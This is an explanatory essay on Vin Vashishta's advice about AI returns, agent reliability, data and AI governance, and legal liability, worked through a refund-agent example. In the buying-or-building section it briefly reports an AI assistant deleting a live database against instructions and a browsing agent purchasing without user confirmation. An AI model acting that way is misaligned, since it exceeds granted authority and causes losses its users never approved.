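# Vin Vashishta on AI risk, governance and responsible AI for businesses

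## Vin Vashishta's work and the basic terms

Vin Vashishta is a consultant, author and teacher who advises companies on making money from data and artificial intelligence (AI). He runs V Squared, a consulting firm in Reno, Nevada, and wrote the business book *From Data To Profit* (2023). He also publishes a newsletter called High ROI AI. ROI stands for return on investment, which compares what a project gains with what it costs. His main subject is revenue, but risk is also relevant because a company that uses AI can lose money or treat its customers unfairly, and his audience includes the executives who decide whether to use it.

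### From software to strategy

Vashishta came to AI from ordinary software work. He wrote his first program at 12 and entered college planning to become a civil engineer like his father, but a first-year programming class changed his mind, according to an interview write-up by Sharma (2023), *Mastering the Art of Data Science Strategy*. He hoped to build advanced models at Microsoft, but from 1996 on he found work installing PCs, building websites and running databases. He later worked as a software engineer and led teams, and was laid off twice. After the second layoff, in 2012, he founded V Squared because nobody would hire him to do data science, according to the author's note to *From Data To Profit*. He concluded from both layoffs that he would not last at any company if he produced technology without value.

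According to Vashishta's own profile, reproduced in Stackforce's *Vin Vashishta*, V Squared has worked exclusively since 2012 on helping enterprises earn money from data and AI. But in the interview that Sharma wrote up, he said the work was at first more business intelligence (reports and dashboards on figures a company already holds) than data science. On The Data Engineering Show, a podcast for people who build data systems, he said he spent the first couple of years solving clients' technology problems. Those projects worked but then struggled to keep their momentum, because growing them took bigger budgets that had to be justified. The interviews give a more believable origin for his later advice than the profile does, and a more useful one, because they identify the failure that the advice should prevent.

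Vashishta now mostly advises senior executives, sitting in on calls and explaining what a new technology means for their business. V Squared says its clients include Airbus, Siemens, Walmart and JPMorgan Chase. The 352-page book deals far more with culture, organisation and pricing than with code. One chapter covers "technical strategy", Vashishta's term for a company-wide framework for deciding why and where to use each technology. The book also has short sections on reliability requirements and governing AI products. In Sharma's write-up, Vashishta says some technical readers wanted code, while sales teams and executives liked the book. The newsletter comes out twice a week, and Reletter's June 2026 directory entry, *High ROI AI*, lists 721 issues and hundreds of paying subscribers.

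### Starting from the return

Vashishta's first rule is to know what a project should earn before starting it. On The Data Engineering Show, he compared starting without knowing this to giving five dollars to a near-stranger in the street who has not said what it is for. He argued that data teams do much the same when they take every request from the business at face value.

Suppose an online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month and wants AI to answer them. Vashishta would have it start with the business objective, which might be a lower cost per request or losing fewer customers over slow refunds. Those aims could lead to quite different systems. The retailer should then ask whether it needs AI at all. Vashishta welcomes executives who ask why existing reports or ordinary code won't do, because a data team has to start with value to answer them. If most requests concern unopened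 goods under $50, a few lines of conventional software could approve them for almost nothing.

Even if the answer to that question favours AI, a business may see little return if it fits AI into its old way of working. In a 2026 interview with Supply Chain Now, a logistics podcast, Vashishta said that the gain comes from redesigning the workflow, which he calls "workflow reorchestration". For example, an AI that writes a clerk's usual emails saves a little typing, but it might save a good deal more work if it collected the order history, settled the simple cases and passed the rest to a person with the relevant facts.

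Vashishta sets a budget only after estimating the return. His interviewer, Scott Luton, cited McKinsey figures showing that 5% of companies came in under their AI budgets and more than half overshot by more than 10%. Vashishta replied that nobody can say what the right budget was without knowing the return. The estimate determines how much the company can spend, and that limit rules out some designs. Running costs need particular care because AI costs money each time it handles a request, in a way that conventional software does not.

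Next, Vashishta advises data teams to produce a couple of early successes with a visible effect on revenue or cost, and to use them to ask for more. People call these quick wins, he said, but "they're not so quick." A course at his training business, High ROI Data Science, is also advertised as teaching initiatives that deliver value incrementally. The retailer might start with one product line, move to disputed claims once the first results are in, and later add a model that predicts which goods will be returned.

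Benjamin Wagner, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that this looked circular, because early wins persuade executives only if the team can already show that the wins made money. Vashishta replied that the team should have estimated the return before it began. This only partly answers the objection, because a company new to AI has the least to base such an estimate on. Its first figure will be partly a guess, so the first small project has to test that guess as well as make money.

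### Risk as a line in the sum

On this approach, a risk is anything that might stop a deployment from earning its return. Suppose a clerk costs the retailer $6 per request and the AI costs $1, a saving of $5. Vashishta's account of costs and returns in the Supply Chain Now interview stops about there, but errors belong in the same calculation. If the AI gets 2 requests in 100 wrong, and each error costs $100 in wrong payments and lost business, errors cost $2 per request on average. The saving drops to $3 per request, or $30,000 a month, and the retailer must still recover the cost of building the system from that. If the AI gets 5 requests in 100 wrong, errors cancel the entire saving.

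In general the monthly gain, before the cost of building, is

N × (S − C − p × L)

where N is the number of requests, S the old cost of handling one, C the AI's running cost for one, p the share it gets wrong and L the average loss from an error.

A monthly average is a poor measure of rare, large losses. A 1-in-100 chance each month of a $1 million lawsuit lowers the average by only $10,000, so the deployment still looks profitable. If the lawsuit happens, it wipes out most of three years' gains.

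Vashishta told Supply Chain Now's listeners to make consultants explain the risks of each step, how to spot trouble early and what to do if it comes. But he also uses "risk management" in a sense that a compliance officer would not expect. He uses it to describe the mindset of leaders who cut costs because they see no path to growth, which he thinks is on its way out. He says boards and investors now reward an "opportunistic" mindset instead.

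Whether AI endangers society is a separate question. It concerns harm to people who are not involved in the deployment, for example through misuse or through systems that humans can no longer control, and a company's return may not reflect any of that harm. Vashishta takes no position on this question in either podcast interview. He comes closest in newsletter posts about jobs, one of which opens by rejecting the idea that AI and agents are replacing people.

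### The basic terms, in the refund case

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and taking actions. The retailer's agent would read the customer's message, look up the order, check it against the refund policy and send the money. Vashishta breaks this down into an intent (what the user wants), a workflow that serves it, and the inputs and permitted tools at each step. The retailer could instead use a chatbot that only drafts replies and have a clerk pay the refunds. The clerk could then catch a bad draft before paying, whereas an agent may send the money before anyone checks.

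A *hallucination* is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. For example, an AI might tell a customer that a shop accepts returns for 90 days when the policy allows 30 and no document mentions 90. INFORMS's *Why Generative AI Fails* uses the word for output with "little basis in reality" that is often incorrect. The IEEE Computer Society reserves "true hallucinations" for wholly invented content, which it separates from slips, such as a wrong year, and from faulty conclusions drawn from correct facts. This stricter usage is somewhat useful because different errors need different fixes. If the AI misreads a purchase date, the retailer should check how it retrieves orders, but if it invents a policy, the retailer should tie its answers to the written one.

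*AI governance* means the rules, roles and checks by which a company decides what its AI may do and who is responsible for it. The retailer might let the agent pay up to $50 on its own, make one named manager responsible for that limit, and have someone read a sample of decisions every week. Vashishta says bluntly that "you're responsible for what the agent does". Bain's *What Is AI Governance* also includes the cost of AI operations in its definition, which brings governance close to Vashishta's budgeting.

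*Compliance*, a narrower term, means meeting the duties that laws, regulators and contracts impose. A statute may entitle the customer to a refund regardless of the shop's policy, and the shop's contract with its card processor may determine how it pays that refund. A company can comply fully and still govern badly. For example, an agent that refunds everyone who asks may use up the shop's cash without breaking any law.

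*Data governance* is control over what data a company holds, its meaning and quality, and who or what may use it. Suppose "delivered" in the retailer's records actually means the parcel left the warehouse. Experienced clerks know this and allow for it, but an agent would count the 30 days from the wrong date. Vashishta told Supply Chain Now that experts silently make up for bad data every day, and that companies discover how much they relied on this when they hand the work to an agent. He still thinks companies can start before cleaning up everything. "Nothing has to be perfect for you to start", he said. This is sound advice for a trial that people watch closely, but less so for an agent that pays out money on its own.

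*Responsible AI* is the aim of building and using AI so that it is safe, fair, lawful and accountable. A speaker in William Blair's *Can AI Be Ethical* uses it as an umbrella term for ethics, regulation, governance and safety. Of all these terms, it is the hardest to reconcile with return on investment. If the AI wrongly refuses a $40 refund and the customer gives up, the retailer keeps the $40 and its figures improve. A return-on-investment calculation counts an error only when it costs the company money, so somebody has to decide beforehand that wrongful refusals matter and then look for them.

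### What the advice rests on

Vashishta argues mostly from experience. His interviews, book and newsletter posts draw on his consulting work and offer few measurements that an outsider could check. On The Data Engineering Show, for example, he said he had never seen a dashboard with a positive return. The host, who had co-founded a dashboard company, agreed. The claim may well be true of the dashboards Vashishta has seen, but he gave no costs or returns for any of them.

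The largest claim, about results for clients, is the hardest to assess. AtScale's *Vin Vashista*, an older biography, says V Squared has helped clients deliver products with more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. High ROI Data Science's *Courses & Certifications*, his 2026 course catalogue, puts the figure at over $4 billion in "business value" for clients. These are different quantities and need not conflict, but neither source explains how its figure was calculated. "Value" might mean revenue, profit or savings, over any number of years, and nothing indicates what the clients would have earned without V Squared. That last omission is serious by Vashishta's own standard, because he told Supply Chain Now that a strategist must show what a framework achieves beyond what the client could have managed alone.

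Vashishta sometimes cites outside research. On The Data Engineering Show, he recalled a McKinsey study in which companies with several AI systems in production placed the most value on leaders, "translators" and strategists, while companies with fewer systems placed it on researchers and data scientists. This fits his view that firms fail because they lack strategy, but it may also be that companies running many systems need more people to manage them.

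The finding also favours what Vashishta sells. He tells companies they need technical strategists, and he sells a $595 certification for technical strategists, along with other courses starting at $175. According to his profile, he has trained over 9,000 people and has partnerships with NVIDIA and Dell, both of which profit when companies buy AI hardware. However, he told the podcast's audience not to pay him by the hour for more than a year and to train their own staff instead. That advice would cost him consulting fees, though it might bring him students.

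A commercial interest is a reason to check advice, but it doesn't prove the advice wrong. Much of this advice is easy to check. The retailer knows how many refund requests it receives and what each one costs to answer, and a month's trial on one product line would show how far off its estimate was.

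## Deciding what AI can be trusted to do

### Sorting the tasks

Before starting an agent project with a client, Vashishta goes through one of the client's real workflows and sorts its tasks into those an agent can manage, those it can't, and those it should leave to people. He describes this at the start of a newsletter post from late May 2026, which Reletter reproduces. He doesn't quantify "can manage" there, and he doesn't set a reliability threshold or discuss hallucinations in either podcast interview, so a company that uses the exercise has to supply its own tests.

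Reliability is how consistently a system does a given task correctly in real use. At the online retailer, an agent can probably read a customer's message and find the order reliably enough. It can't verify what is in a returned box that nobody at the warehouse has opened. And it probably shouldn't accuse a customer of fraud, even if its guesses are usually right, because a later apology won't undo a false accusation. Better models and better-connected systems will expand what an agent can do much more than what it should do, which depends on who gets hurt when it is wrong.

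Vashishta's three groups leave out simpler automation, such as fixed rules, which McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* points out can be more reliable than an agent. For example, counting the days since delivery takes only subtraction, which a line of ordinary code does the same way every time.

The right group for a task also depends on whether a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. So "decide a disputed refund" might belong under "can manage" if a clerk approves each payment, but under "shouldn't" if the agent sends the money itself.

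### Data that a model can use

Vashishta argued on The Data Engineering Show that companies have mostly gathered data to display it. A sales team keeps its figures in a sales database connected to sales apps, because nobody sees why human resources would need them. Data professionals call such a closed-off store a silo. A silo works well enough for reports, because the sales manager reading one knows what the figures leave out. A model lacks that context unless someone has recorded it. Vashishta concludes that data gathered for reports is useful for reports, but that data science needs a different kind.

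Suppose a batch of the retailer's kettles leaks. The warehouse has a note about the batch, but the customer service records show only that people want refunds. A clerk who heard about the leak over lunch approves the claims, even on day 40. An agent that sees only the customer service records refuses the late claims because the policy allows 30 days.

Copying both databases into one place wouldn't necessarily help. Vashishta told the podcast's hosts that most company data is worthless even after a company centralises it, and that moving bad data costs as much as gathering good data. He gave no figures for either claim. His alternative is "centralizing knowledge, not data", preferably in a knowledge graph, which is a map of how facts and concepts relate. *Navigating the Data Revolution*, another interview with him, on the MongoDB Podcast, has the same theme. The retailer's graph might link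 this kettle to batch 7, batch 7 to a leaking seal, and a leaking seal to a rule that allows refunds after 30 days. If someone has entered the leak, an agent that follows those links can reach the right answer even though no single record contains it.

Engineers at Salesforce ran into a version of this problem when they wanted an agent to change settings safely across thousands of live services. The same processor setting could appear in several places with different values. They tried prompts, then longer prompts, then several agents, but none made the results reliable. This supports Vashishta's emphasis on data, but it doesn't quite fit the idea that people fill the gaps from experience, because experienced engineers at Salesforce often had to investigate before they knew which value applied. In a case like that, a company has to settle the answer before anyone can write it down for a machine.

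The claim that models can't cope with poor data is also too broad. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, reordered them and changed date formats, most models did nearly as well as before. However, those changes left the meaning intact, and the tests did not include larger ones, such as a new database design. Untidy formatting is probably a smaller problem than the retailer's wrongly labelled "delivered" dates. This gives some support to Vashishta's view that a company can start before its data is perfect, provided it knows which fields are misleading.

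The practical work of data governance is mostly dull. Each important term needs one definition and a named person who maintains it. The company needs a rule for which record to use when two conflict, and experts have to spend time writing down the exceptions they now keep in their heads. Joining silos also creates a risk, because a silo keeps data away from people who shouldn't see it. An agent that can read data across departments might give one customer another's address, so its permissions have to be at least as narrow as a clerk's.

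### The errors that remain

Good data should reduce errors caused by missing or contradictory facts, as well as hallucinations in which a model fills a gap in the written policy with something plausible. But an agent can still get the refund wrong even when it has the right facts.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent talking to a simulated customer. It has a database of correct records and a written policy, and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

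Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They grouped their 12 measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their score for consistent outcomes takes the share of runs that succeed on a task, *p*, and computes

(2*p* − 1)²

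before averaging over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five, because the score deliberately ignores whether the agent is any good. Four successes give 0.36. Three give only 0.04, which would be the score of an agent that correctly approves a refund three times and wrongly denies the same refund twice.

Consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Over two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. For every model, the most common rule violation in the customer service test was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This is awkward for the retailer because the agents made these mistakes despite having clean records and written rules. However, the newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious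 violations were rare.

Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported on an earlier version of the research, in which the best models scored 85% for overall reliability and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest for consistent outcomes, at 73%. Reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general tasks and one-seventh as fast in customer service. The researchers have since corrected a mistake in how they calculated consistency and added newer models. They now find moderate reliability gains in customer service and barely any on the general tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier ratios. Reliability lags accuracy in both versions, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to quote.

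Other reasons for caution are that the sample of 26 airline tasks is small, another AI model judged the safety violations, and models newer than May 2026 may do better. For anyone planning human review, the most important finding is that most models' confidence scores in the customer service test were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A retailer that sends a clerk only the cases in which its agent reports low confidence could therefore miss most of the errors. It looks safer to choose cases by the amount at stake and to include refusals as well as payments.

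### Buying or building

Vashishta favours buying tools that are not core to the business, and he calls vendors' tools secure. Refund tools seem reasonable for most shops to buy, though perhaps not for one that competes on its returns service. Case Western Reserve University makes a similar distinction in its advice on custom software, arguing that vendors design for the median customer, so no vendor will build whatever makes one company different.

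According to the same advice, building has become far cheaper. A small team can now prototype an internal application in weeks, whereas five years ago it took months and a six-figure budget. A prototype still needs work before it can handle other people's money, but cheaper building weakens the old case for buying. Khamooshi (2026), in *Has AI reopened the custom vs off-the-shelf software debate?*, argues that the main constraint has moved from coding to governance, clear workflows and accountability for decisions. If so, a company that buys an agent avoids the coding, which has become cheap, but still has to sort the tasks, define its terms and decide who answers for mistakes.

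"Secure" is the weaker part of Vashishta's advice. Rabanser and colleagues cite two commercial products that failed without an intruder. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Even if a vendor keeps every hacker out, its agent can still do damage with the access the customer gave it. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks, so their results neither support nor refute the claim about security in the narrow sense. They do show that buyers are wrong to assume a secure product is reliable.

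Switching vendors may not help much either, because models from all three companies had similar reliability. Fortune (2025) reported a CB Insights finding that nearly half of customers using AI agents named reliability as a concern, more than any other concern. A vendor's model update may also change how a purchased agent behaves, so the retailer would have to repeat its tests after each update.

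The Replit case suggests that companies should set limits in the systems an agent uses, whether they buy the agent or build it. Replit's assistant had been told not to delete the database, but it was still able to. If the retailer wants a $50 limit on automatic refunds, it should set that limit in the payment system, where the agent can't exceed it, as well as in the agent's instructions.

### The refund case in numbers

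An agent that works in steps can make an error at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. In an example from the IEEE Computer Society, a seven-step workflow with a 10% error rate at each step succeeds only 48% of the time.

In an illustrative month, with figures that are not Vashishta's, the retailer has 10,000 disputed refunds. These are harder than ordinary requests and cost staff $8 each to settle, or $80,000 in all. An agent needs 20 steps per case and gets each step right 99% of the time, so it gets every step right in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰) and fails in about 1,820. If a failure costs $200 on average and running the agent costs $1 per case, the agent's total cost is about $374,000.

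Now the retailer pays a clerk $2 per case to review the agent's work, and the clerk catches 90% of failures. About 182 failures get through and cost $36,400. Adding $10,000 for the agent and $20,000 for the review brings the total to $66,400, less than the $80,000 for staff.

This leaves out the cost of properly settling the 1,638 bad cases the clerk has caught. At the usual $8 each, they add about $13,100 and bring the total to about $79,500, so almost none of the saving remains.

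| Monthly cost for 10,000 cases | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before review | 1,820 | 198 |
| Agent alone | $374,000 | $49,600 |
| Agent with review | $66,400 | $34,000 |
| Agent with review, redoing the failures caught | $79,500 | $35,400 |
| Staff alone | $80,000 | $80,000 |

At 99.9% accuracy per step, the agent saves money even without review, and review saves more. VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling a demo that works 90% of the time "just the first nine". In the refund case, almost all the profit comes from the third nine, the improvement from 99% to 99.9%. Reviewing every case saves money until accuracy reaches about 99.94% per step. Above that, the clerk's time costs more than the errors that review prevents.

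In general, the monthly cost is

N × (C + R + p(1 − k)L + pkS)

where R is the cost of reviewing one case, k is the share of failures that review catches, and the other letters mean what they did in the earlier formula for the monthly gain.

The catch rate matters a great deal at 99% per step. If the clerk catches 70% of failures instead of 90%, the total rises to about $149,000, nearly twice the cost of using staff alone. A $2 review gives the clerk a quarter of the time staff spend on a case to spot a mistake somewhere in 20 steps. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), an essay on whether AI tools pay for themselves, warns that checking costs more than managers expect and that both its cost and the AI's success rate are hard to measure precisely. *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, goes further, saying that for most business processes anything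 below 99% reliability means checking every output, which wipes out the gains. In the refund case, however, 99.9% per step gets 98% of whole cases right, which is below that threshold, and the retailer can check every one and still save more than half its costs.

Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic. If the errors all fall in the same difficult cases, 99% accuracy per step could mean only 100 failures in 10,000 cases, and the agent alone would cost $30,000. If no two errors fall in the same case, there would be 2,000 failures. Agents can also notice a mistake and go back. A speaker quoted by Fortune warned that a 1% error rate compounds over 5,000 steps until a correct answer is a matter of chance. Multiplying the success rates of those steps would put the odds of success below one in a billion trillion, so this calculation can't be a good description of any agent that finishes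 long jobs.

Published figures sometimes rely on the same multiplication. Kahn describes three medical tools, with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%, that reached only 74% when a study chained them together. The product of those accuracies is also 74%, so the result may have been calculated rather than measured.

Clustered errors also have a drawback. If an agent misreads one clause of the refund policy, it may decide every case under that clause wrongly on the same day, and a clerk who misreads it the same way will approve them all.

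The staff figure is low because it includes no cost for errors. If staff get 1% of cases wrong, at the same $200 per mistake, their cost rises to $100,000 and the reviewed agent looks better again. The $200 is also an average over very different mistakes, including wrongful refusals that may cost the retailer nothing.

Giving the agent fewer steps may be easier than perfecting each one. If ordinary code takes over ten of the 20 steps and never fails, and the agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of the other ten, there are about 956 failures, and the total cost, including review and rework, falls to about $56,000. This is a good financial reason to do Vashishta's task-by-task sorting properly and to include McKinsey's simpler tools in it.

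The retailer could estimate which column of the table it is in by running the agent on 200 old disputes whose correct outcomes it knows, without letting it pay anyone. If steps fail independently, it should see about 36 failures at a 99% success rate per step and about four at 99.9%. Running each dispute five times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, would also show whether the agent gives the same customer the same answer each time. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves such a trial. Two hundred disputes are far too few to reveal a very expensive error that happens once in 10,000 cases, so the payment limit should stay in place even after a good result.

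## Governance as part of business strategy, and what the law still requires

### Why Vashishta starts with strategy

Payment limits, trials and human review all cost money, and Vashishta thinks companies will keep refusing to spend it unless the work is part of a strategy that the whole business shares. In the AtScale podcast interview *Data Strategy, Data Monetization, and More with Vin Vashishta*, he advises, "Get technology out of the driver's seat", because technology left to itself produces more technology and not necessarily more value. A technical strategy would give every department the same way to decide why and where to use technology.

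In *What Is an AI Center Of Excellence?* (2023), Vashishta describes business units that each look after themselves, running different data systems and often collecting the same data several times. On The Data Engineering Show, he said data teams inherit 10 to 20 years of "technical debt", meaning old shortcuts and neglected systems that somebody must eventually fix. Other departments rarely notice the fixes, so Vashishta argues that security and infrastructure look like pure costs and lose their budgets. He also argues that the chief data officer has to force changes on teams that report to someone else.

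Vashishta suggests tying the same work to a return that another department wants. He told AtScale that the rest of a business "couldn't care less" about moving data into one place until people realise that their own project will finish this year instead of next. That gives the head of sales, for instance, a reason to pay for the same engineering.

Vashishta advises most companies to begin with a central team, or centre of excellence, that owns the infrastructure and sets common standards. When data scientists are scattered, he writes, practices that make models more reliable rarely take hold because nobody leads the effort. Under his plan, senior executives choose which opportunities to pursue, with every business unit represented. Once the standards are established, the company breaks up the centre and moves its specialists into the teams they serve. He cites Meta, which centralised its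 AI staff and later announced that it would spread them out again.

### Extending the argument to AI governance

Vashishta makes the budget argument about security and infrastructure. He comes closest to extending it to governance when he discusses self-service tools, which let staff analyse data without a specialist. He told AtScale that if a company hands these over with poor data and no governance or security, "it just becomes a nightmare", because staff trust bad figures, make bad decisions and then stop trusting data. He recommends that an analyst work alongside each department and check what its staff build. He presents this partly as training, but it is also a governance check.

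His article on centres of excellence does not mention governance or compliance. In a 2024 DataCamp interview, Tiffany Perkins-Munn of JPMorgan Chase, not Vashishta, warned about compliance and new risks from generative AI. In the AtScale pieces, Vashishta does not discuss the EU AI Act or legal liability, and his only remark about regulation is that the casino business is heavily regulated. Applying his argument to AI governance and the law is therefore an inference from his work, not a position he has taken.

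The argument also applies to governance that helps projects make money, although each project may gain only a little. Suppose a system that records every AI decision costs $200,000 a year and saves each of ten projects $30,000 by catching errors sooner. No single project would buy it, but together they would gain $100,000 after paying for it. A central owner with a separate budget solves this problem. *Turn Artificial Intelligence into Proprietary Intelligence*, a Bain consultancy guide by Elk, Whitten and colleagues, recommends aligning AI funding with a company's strategic posture instead of the return on each project. For shared checks, that seems to work better than Vashishta's usual rule of estimating each project's return first.

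In Masters of Scale's *How to Make AI More Responsible*, Navrina Singh says governance "really needs to be front and center to your AI strategy". Singh's reason is how quickly AI can go wrong at scale, not how companies set budgets. Singh runs Credo AI, which sells governance software.

Opinions differ more on who should own AI governance. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said most companies have no governance system yet and called accountability within them "fractured". A July commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a chief AI officer can't do the job alone and that managers across the company must answer for AI in their own teams. Vashishta's plan can accommodate both a central owner and local managers. The central team could write the common rules and run the shared checks, while the refunds manager answers for the refund agent.

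The refunds manager would also have to decide how reliable the agent must be. Vashishta told AtScale that models have levels of reliability, unlike ordinary software, which has fixed functions, so business teams must learn to specify how reliably a system needs to work. A data scientist can measure how often the agent wrongly refuses a claim, but the refunds manager is better placed to judge what rate is acceptable.

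### Getting people to report failures

Vashishta also argues that if a company punishes staff for revealing problems, they will hide them. AI failures are easy to hide because a wrong decision often looks like a right one. Suppose a clerk notices that the refund agent has been refusing valid claims for two weeks. Reporting it may embarrass the manager who championed the project. If the last person to report a fault got the blame for it, the clerk may correct the cases at hand and say nothing about the rest.

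A company that wants to hear about such failures should let staff report them to someone outside the project and not count reports against the team that makes them. Reports will probably rise at first. Their number is a poor measure of safety because an increase could mean that the agent is getting worse or that staff are less afraid to report. Automatic records and random checks of decisions help because they don't depend on staff speaking up.

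According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, courts may ask whether a company failed to correct false AI statements after being told about them. Acting on a written report protects the company better than avoiding one, though a nervous manager may prefer that nobody writes it because it can prove that the company knew. The law firm Hinckley Allen (2025) advises companies to investigate and correct errors promptly and to be able to show that they oversaw their AI reasonably. Fixing an error the day after it is reported helps to show reasonable oversight, while leaving the report unopened for six months is evidence against it.

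### Where returns are a poor guide

Tying governance to returns leaves out harms that never reach the company's accounts, such as the wrongly refused $40 refund. Vashishta's early casino work shows how this could happen on a larger scale. He told AtScale that in 2010 and 2011 he worked on the first system to combine player-tracking data from different casinos. It followed gamblers from casinos near their homes to Las Vegas. Casino owners hated the idea at first, then asked for the data. Vashishta describes the system's value in terms of what the owners learned, and doesn't mention whether the gamblers had agreed to be tracked or how the tracking affected people who were losing more than they could afford. His account contains no evidence that anyone was harmed, but calculating the casinos' return wouldn't have shown whether anyone was.

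Hiring has the same problem. Suppose the online retailer gets 5,000 applications for 50 jobs and buys a tool to rank them. The tool marks down 300 good applicants because they took career breaks. The retailer can still fill all 50 jobs with capable people and save weeks of reading, so its figures look excellent. The harm falls on the 300 applicants, who probably never learn why they were rejected.

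Even when a harm shows up in the company's accounts, the people estimating its cost may want the project to go ahead. In the original refund calculation, raising the error rate from 2% to 5% eliminated the saving, so a team seeking approval could show a saving by being slightly too optimistic about a rate that nobody has measured yet.

Pressure from above makes this worse. Vashishta said on The Data Engineering Show that chief executives who had promised AI results but not delivered them were "sweating" as boards and investors pressed them for money. He suggested that data teams could win support by scaring the executives, as well as through early successes. Fear may well get a project funded, but an executive with a promise to keep is a bad judge of whether the refund agent is ready.

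A company can best answer both objections by writing into its strategy limits that no expected return can override and a review by someone who gains nothing from the launch. The retailer might require a person to read any application before rejecting it, and set separate maximum rates for wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals. The reviewer should see the raw trial results, report to the board and have the power to stop a launch. The company should fund the review from its own budget, not the project's, so that the project's sponsor can't cut the money.

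This keeps the useful part of Vashishta's argument, since the limits now have an owner and a budget. The business must also accept that some governance will lose money. A board can still weaken a limit that becomes expensive, but it would have to do so openly, which is harder than letting a team adjust an estimate.

### When review stops everything

Independent review can also go badly wrong. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), written for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, describes one such case at a global financial firm, called FinCo in the paper. When generative AI appeared in late 2022, FinCo's staff began using unapproved tools to write client messages and summarise reports. Alarmed executives responded with principles, a company-wide policy, review committees and a secure internal system called FinGPT.

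The policy took almost a year and involved hundreds of people, and it was out of date by the time it was finished. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, while a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. Approval for one low-risk agent prototype, which used no sensitive data, took six months. FinGPT already blocked outgoing internet traffic, recorded conversations and masked personal details, yet employees needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use it. Many staff went back to unapproved tools, which became more widespread than before. The board then ordered a redesign.

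FinCo doesn't fit Vashishta's diagnosis very well. Its governance had the board's backing, named committees and a lot of staff time, so a lack of money or owners can't explain the failure. His point about separation from the business fits better. On the committees, people focused on risk consistently outnumbered those arguing for new opportunities, and nobody seems to have counted the cost of delay. If the retailer's refund agent would save $30,000 a month, as originally calculated, a six-month delay would cost $180,000.

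That cost justifies a faster route for a safe system, but not skipping the review of a dangerous one. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe another regulated organisation that sorted its projects into three tiers. High-risk projects went to a full committee, medium-risk projects used platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk projects went ahead with approved tools. The organisation also checked later whether each project's risk had changed. At the retailer, a tool that only drafts replies might go ahead at once, but it would need another review before it could send money.

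This resembles Vashishta's plan to hand simple work back to departments and keep specialists for the hard cases. He estimates that basic reports and descriptive models could handle perhaps 90% of uses. But he sorts work by technical difficulty and expected value, and a simple system can still be dangerous. A ten-line program that rejects job applicants with a gap in their work history needs closer review than a complex model that suggests product descriptions.

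The FinCo case also gives some support for fixed limits. FinCo's principles included a ban on automated decision-making, and the researchers judged the principles sound, though they criticised the slow policy and committees. A clear rule can save time because nobody has to debate it again for each proposal.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the account of the failure. The researchers report that organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices, which rely on a few principles instead of long rulebooks, halved the average time for complex decisions, and that their teams identified opportunities at three times the rate of others. But better-run companies may simply be more likely both to have such practices and to get these results. FinCo is a single anonymous firm, and the briefing ends its story with the order to redesign and reports no results.

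### What courts have held companies to

A company can choose its own limits, but the law imposes others regardless of the expected return. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is an early example. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

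The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would count against any retailer whose chatbot invents a returns policy.

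The small award also shows why legal liability may not correct a company's incentives. Suppose a chatbot error saves a company C$650 each time it misleads a customer, and only 1 customer in 100 brings a claim. At about C$812 per successful claim, the company expects to pay roughly C$8 per misled customer, so the error is profitable. Bad publicity might change that, but not every mistake gets widespread attention.

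Larger claims have followed, some from people who were never customers. In March 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with 200 employees, sued Google over an AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes that case and another from April 2025, in which the activist Robby Starbuck sued over a chatbot's false claim about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The parties in Starbuck's case settled four months later. A settlement doesn't establish liability, but it shows that harm to an outsider can cost a company money. According to Bloomberg Government, companies may also lose the US legal protection platforms have for their users' posts if a court treats the AI's words as the company's own.

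Companies can also be sued over AI under product liability law. Hinckley Allen reports that on May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The ruling did not decide who was at fault.

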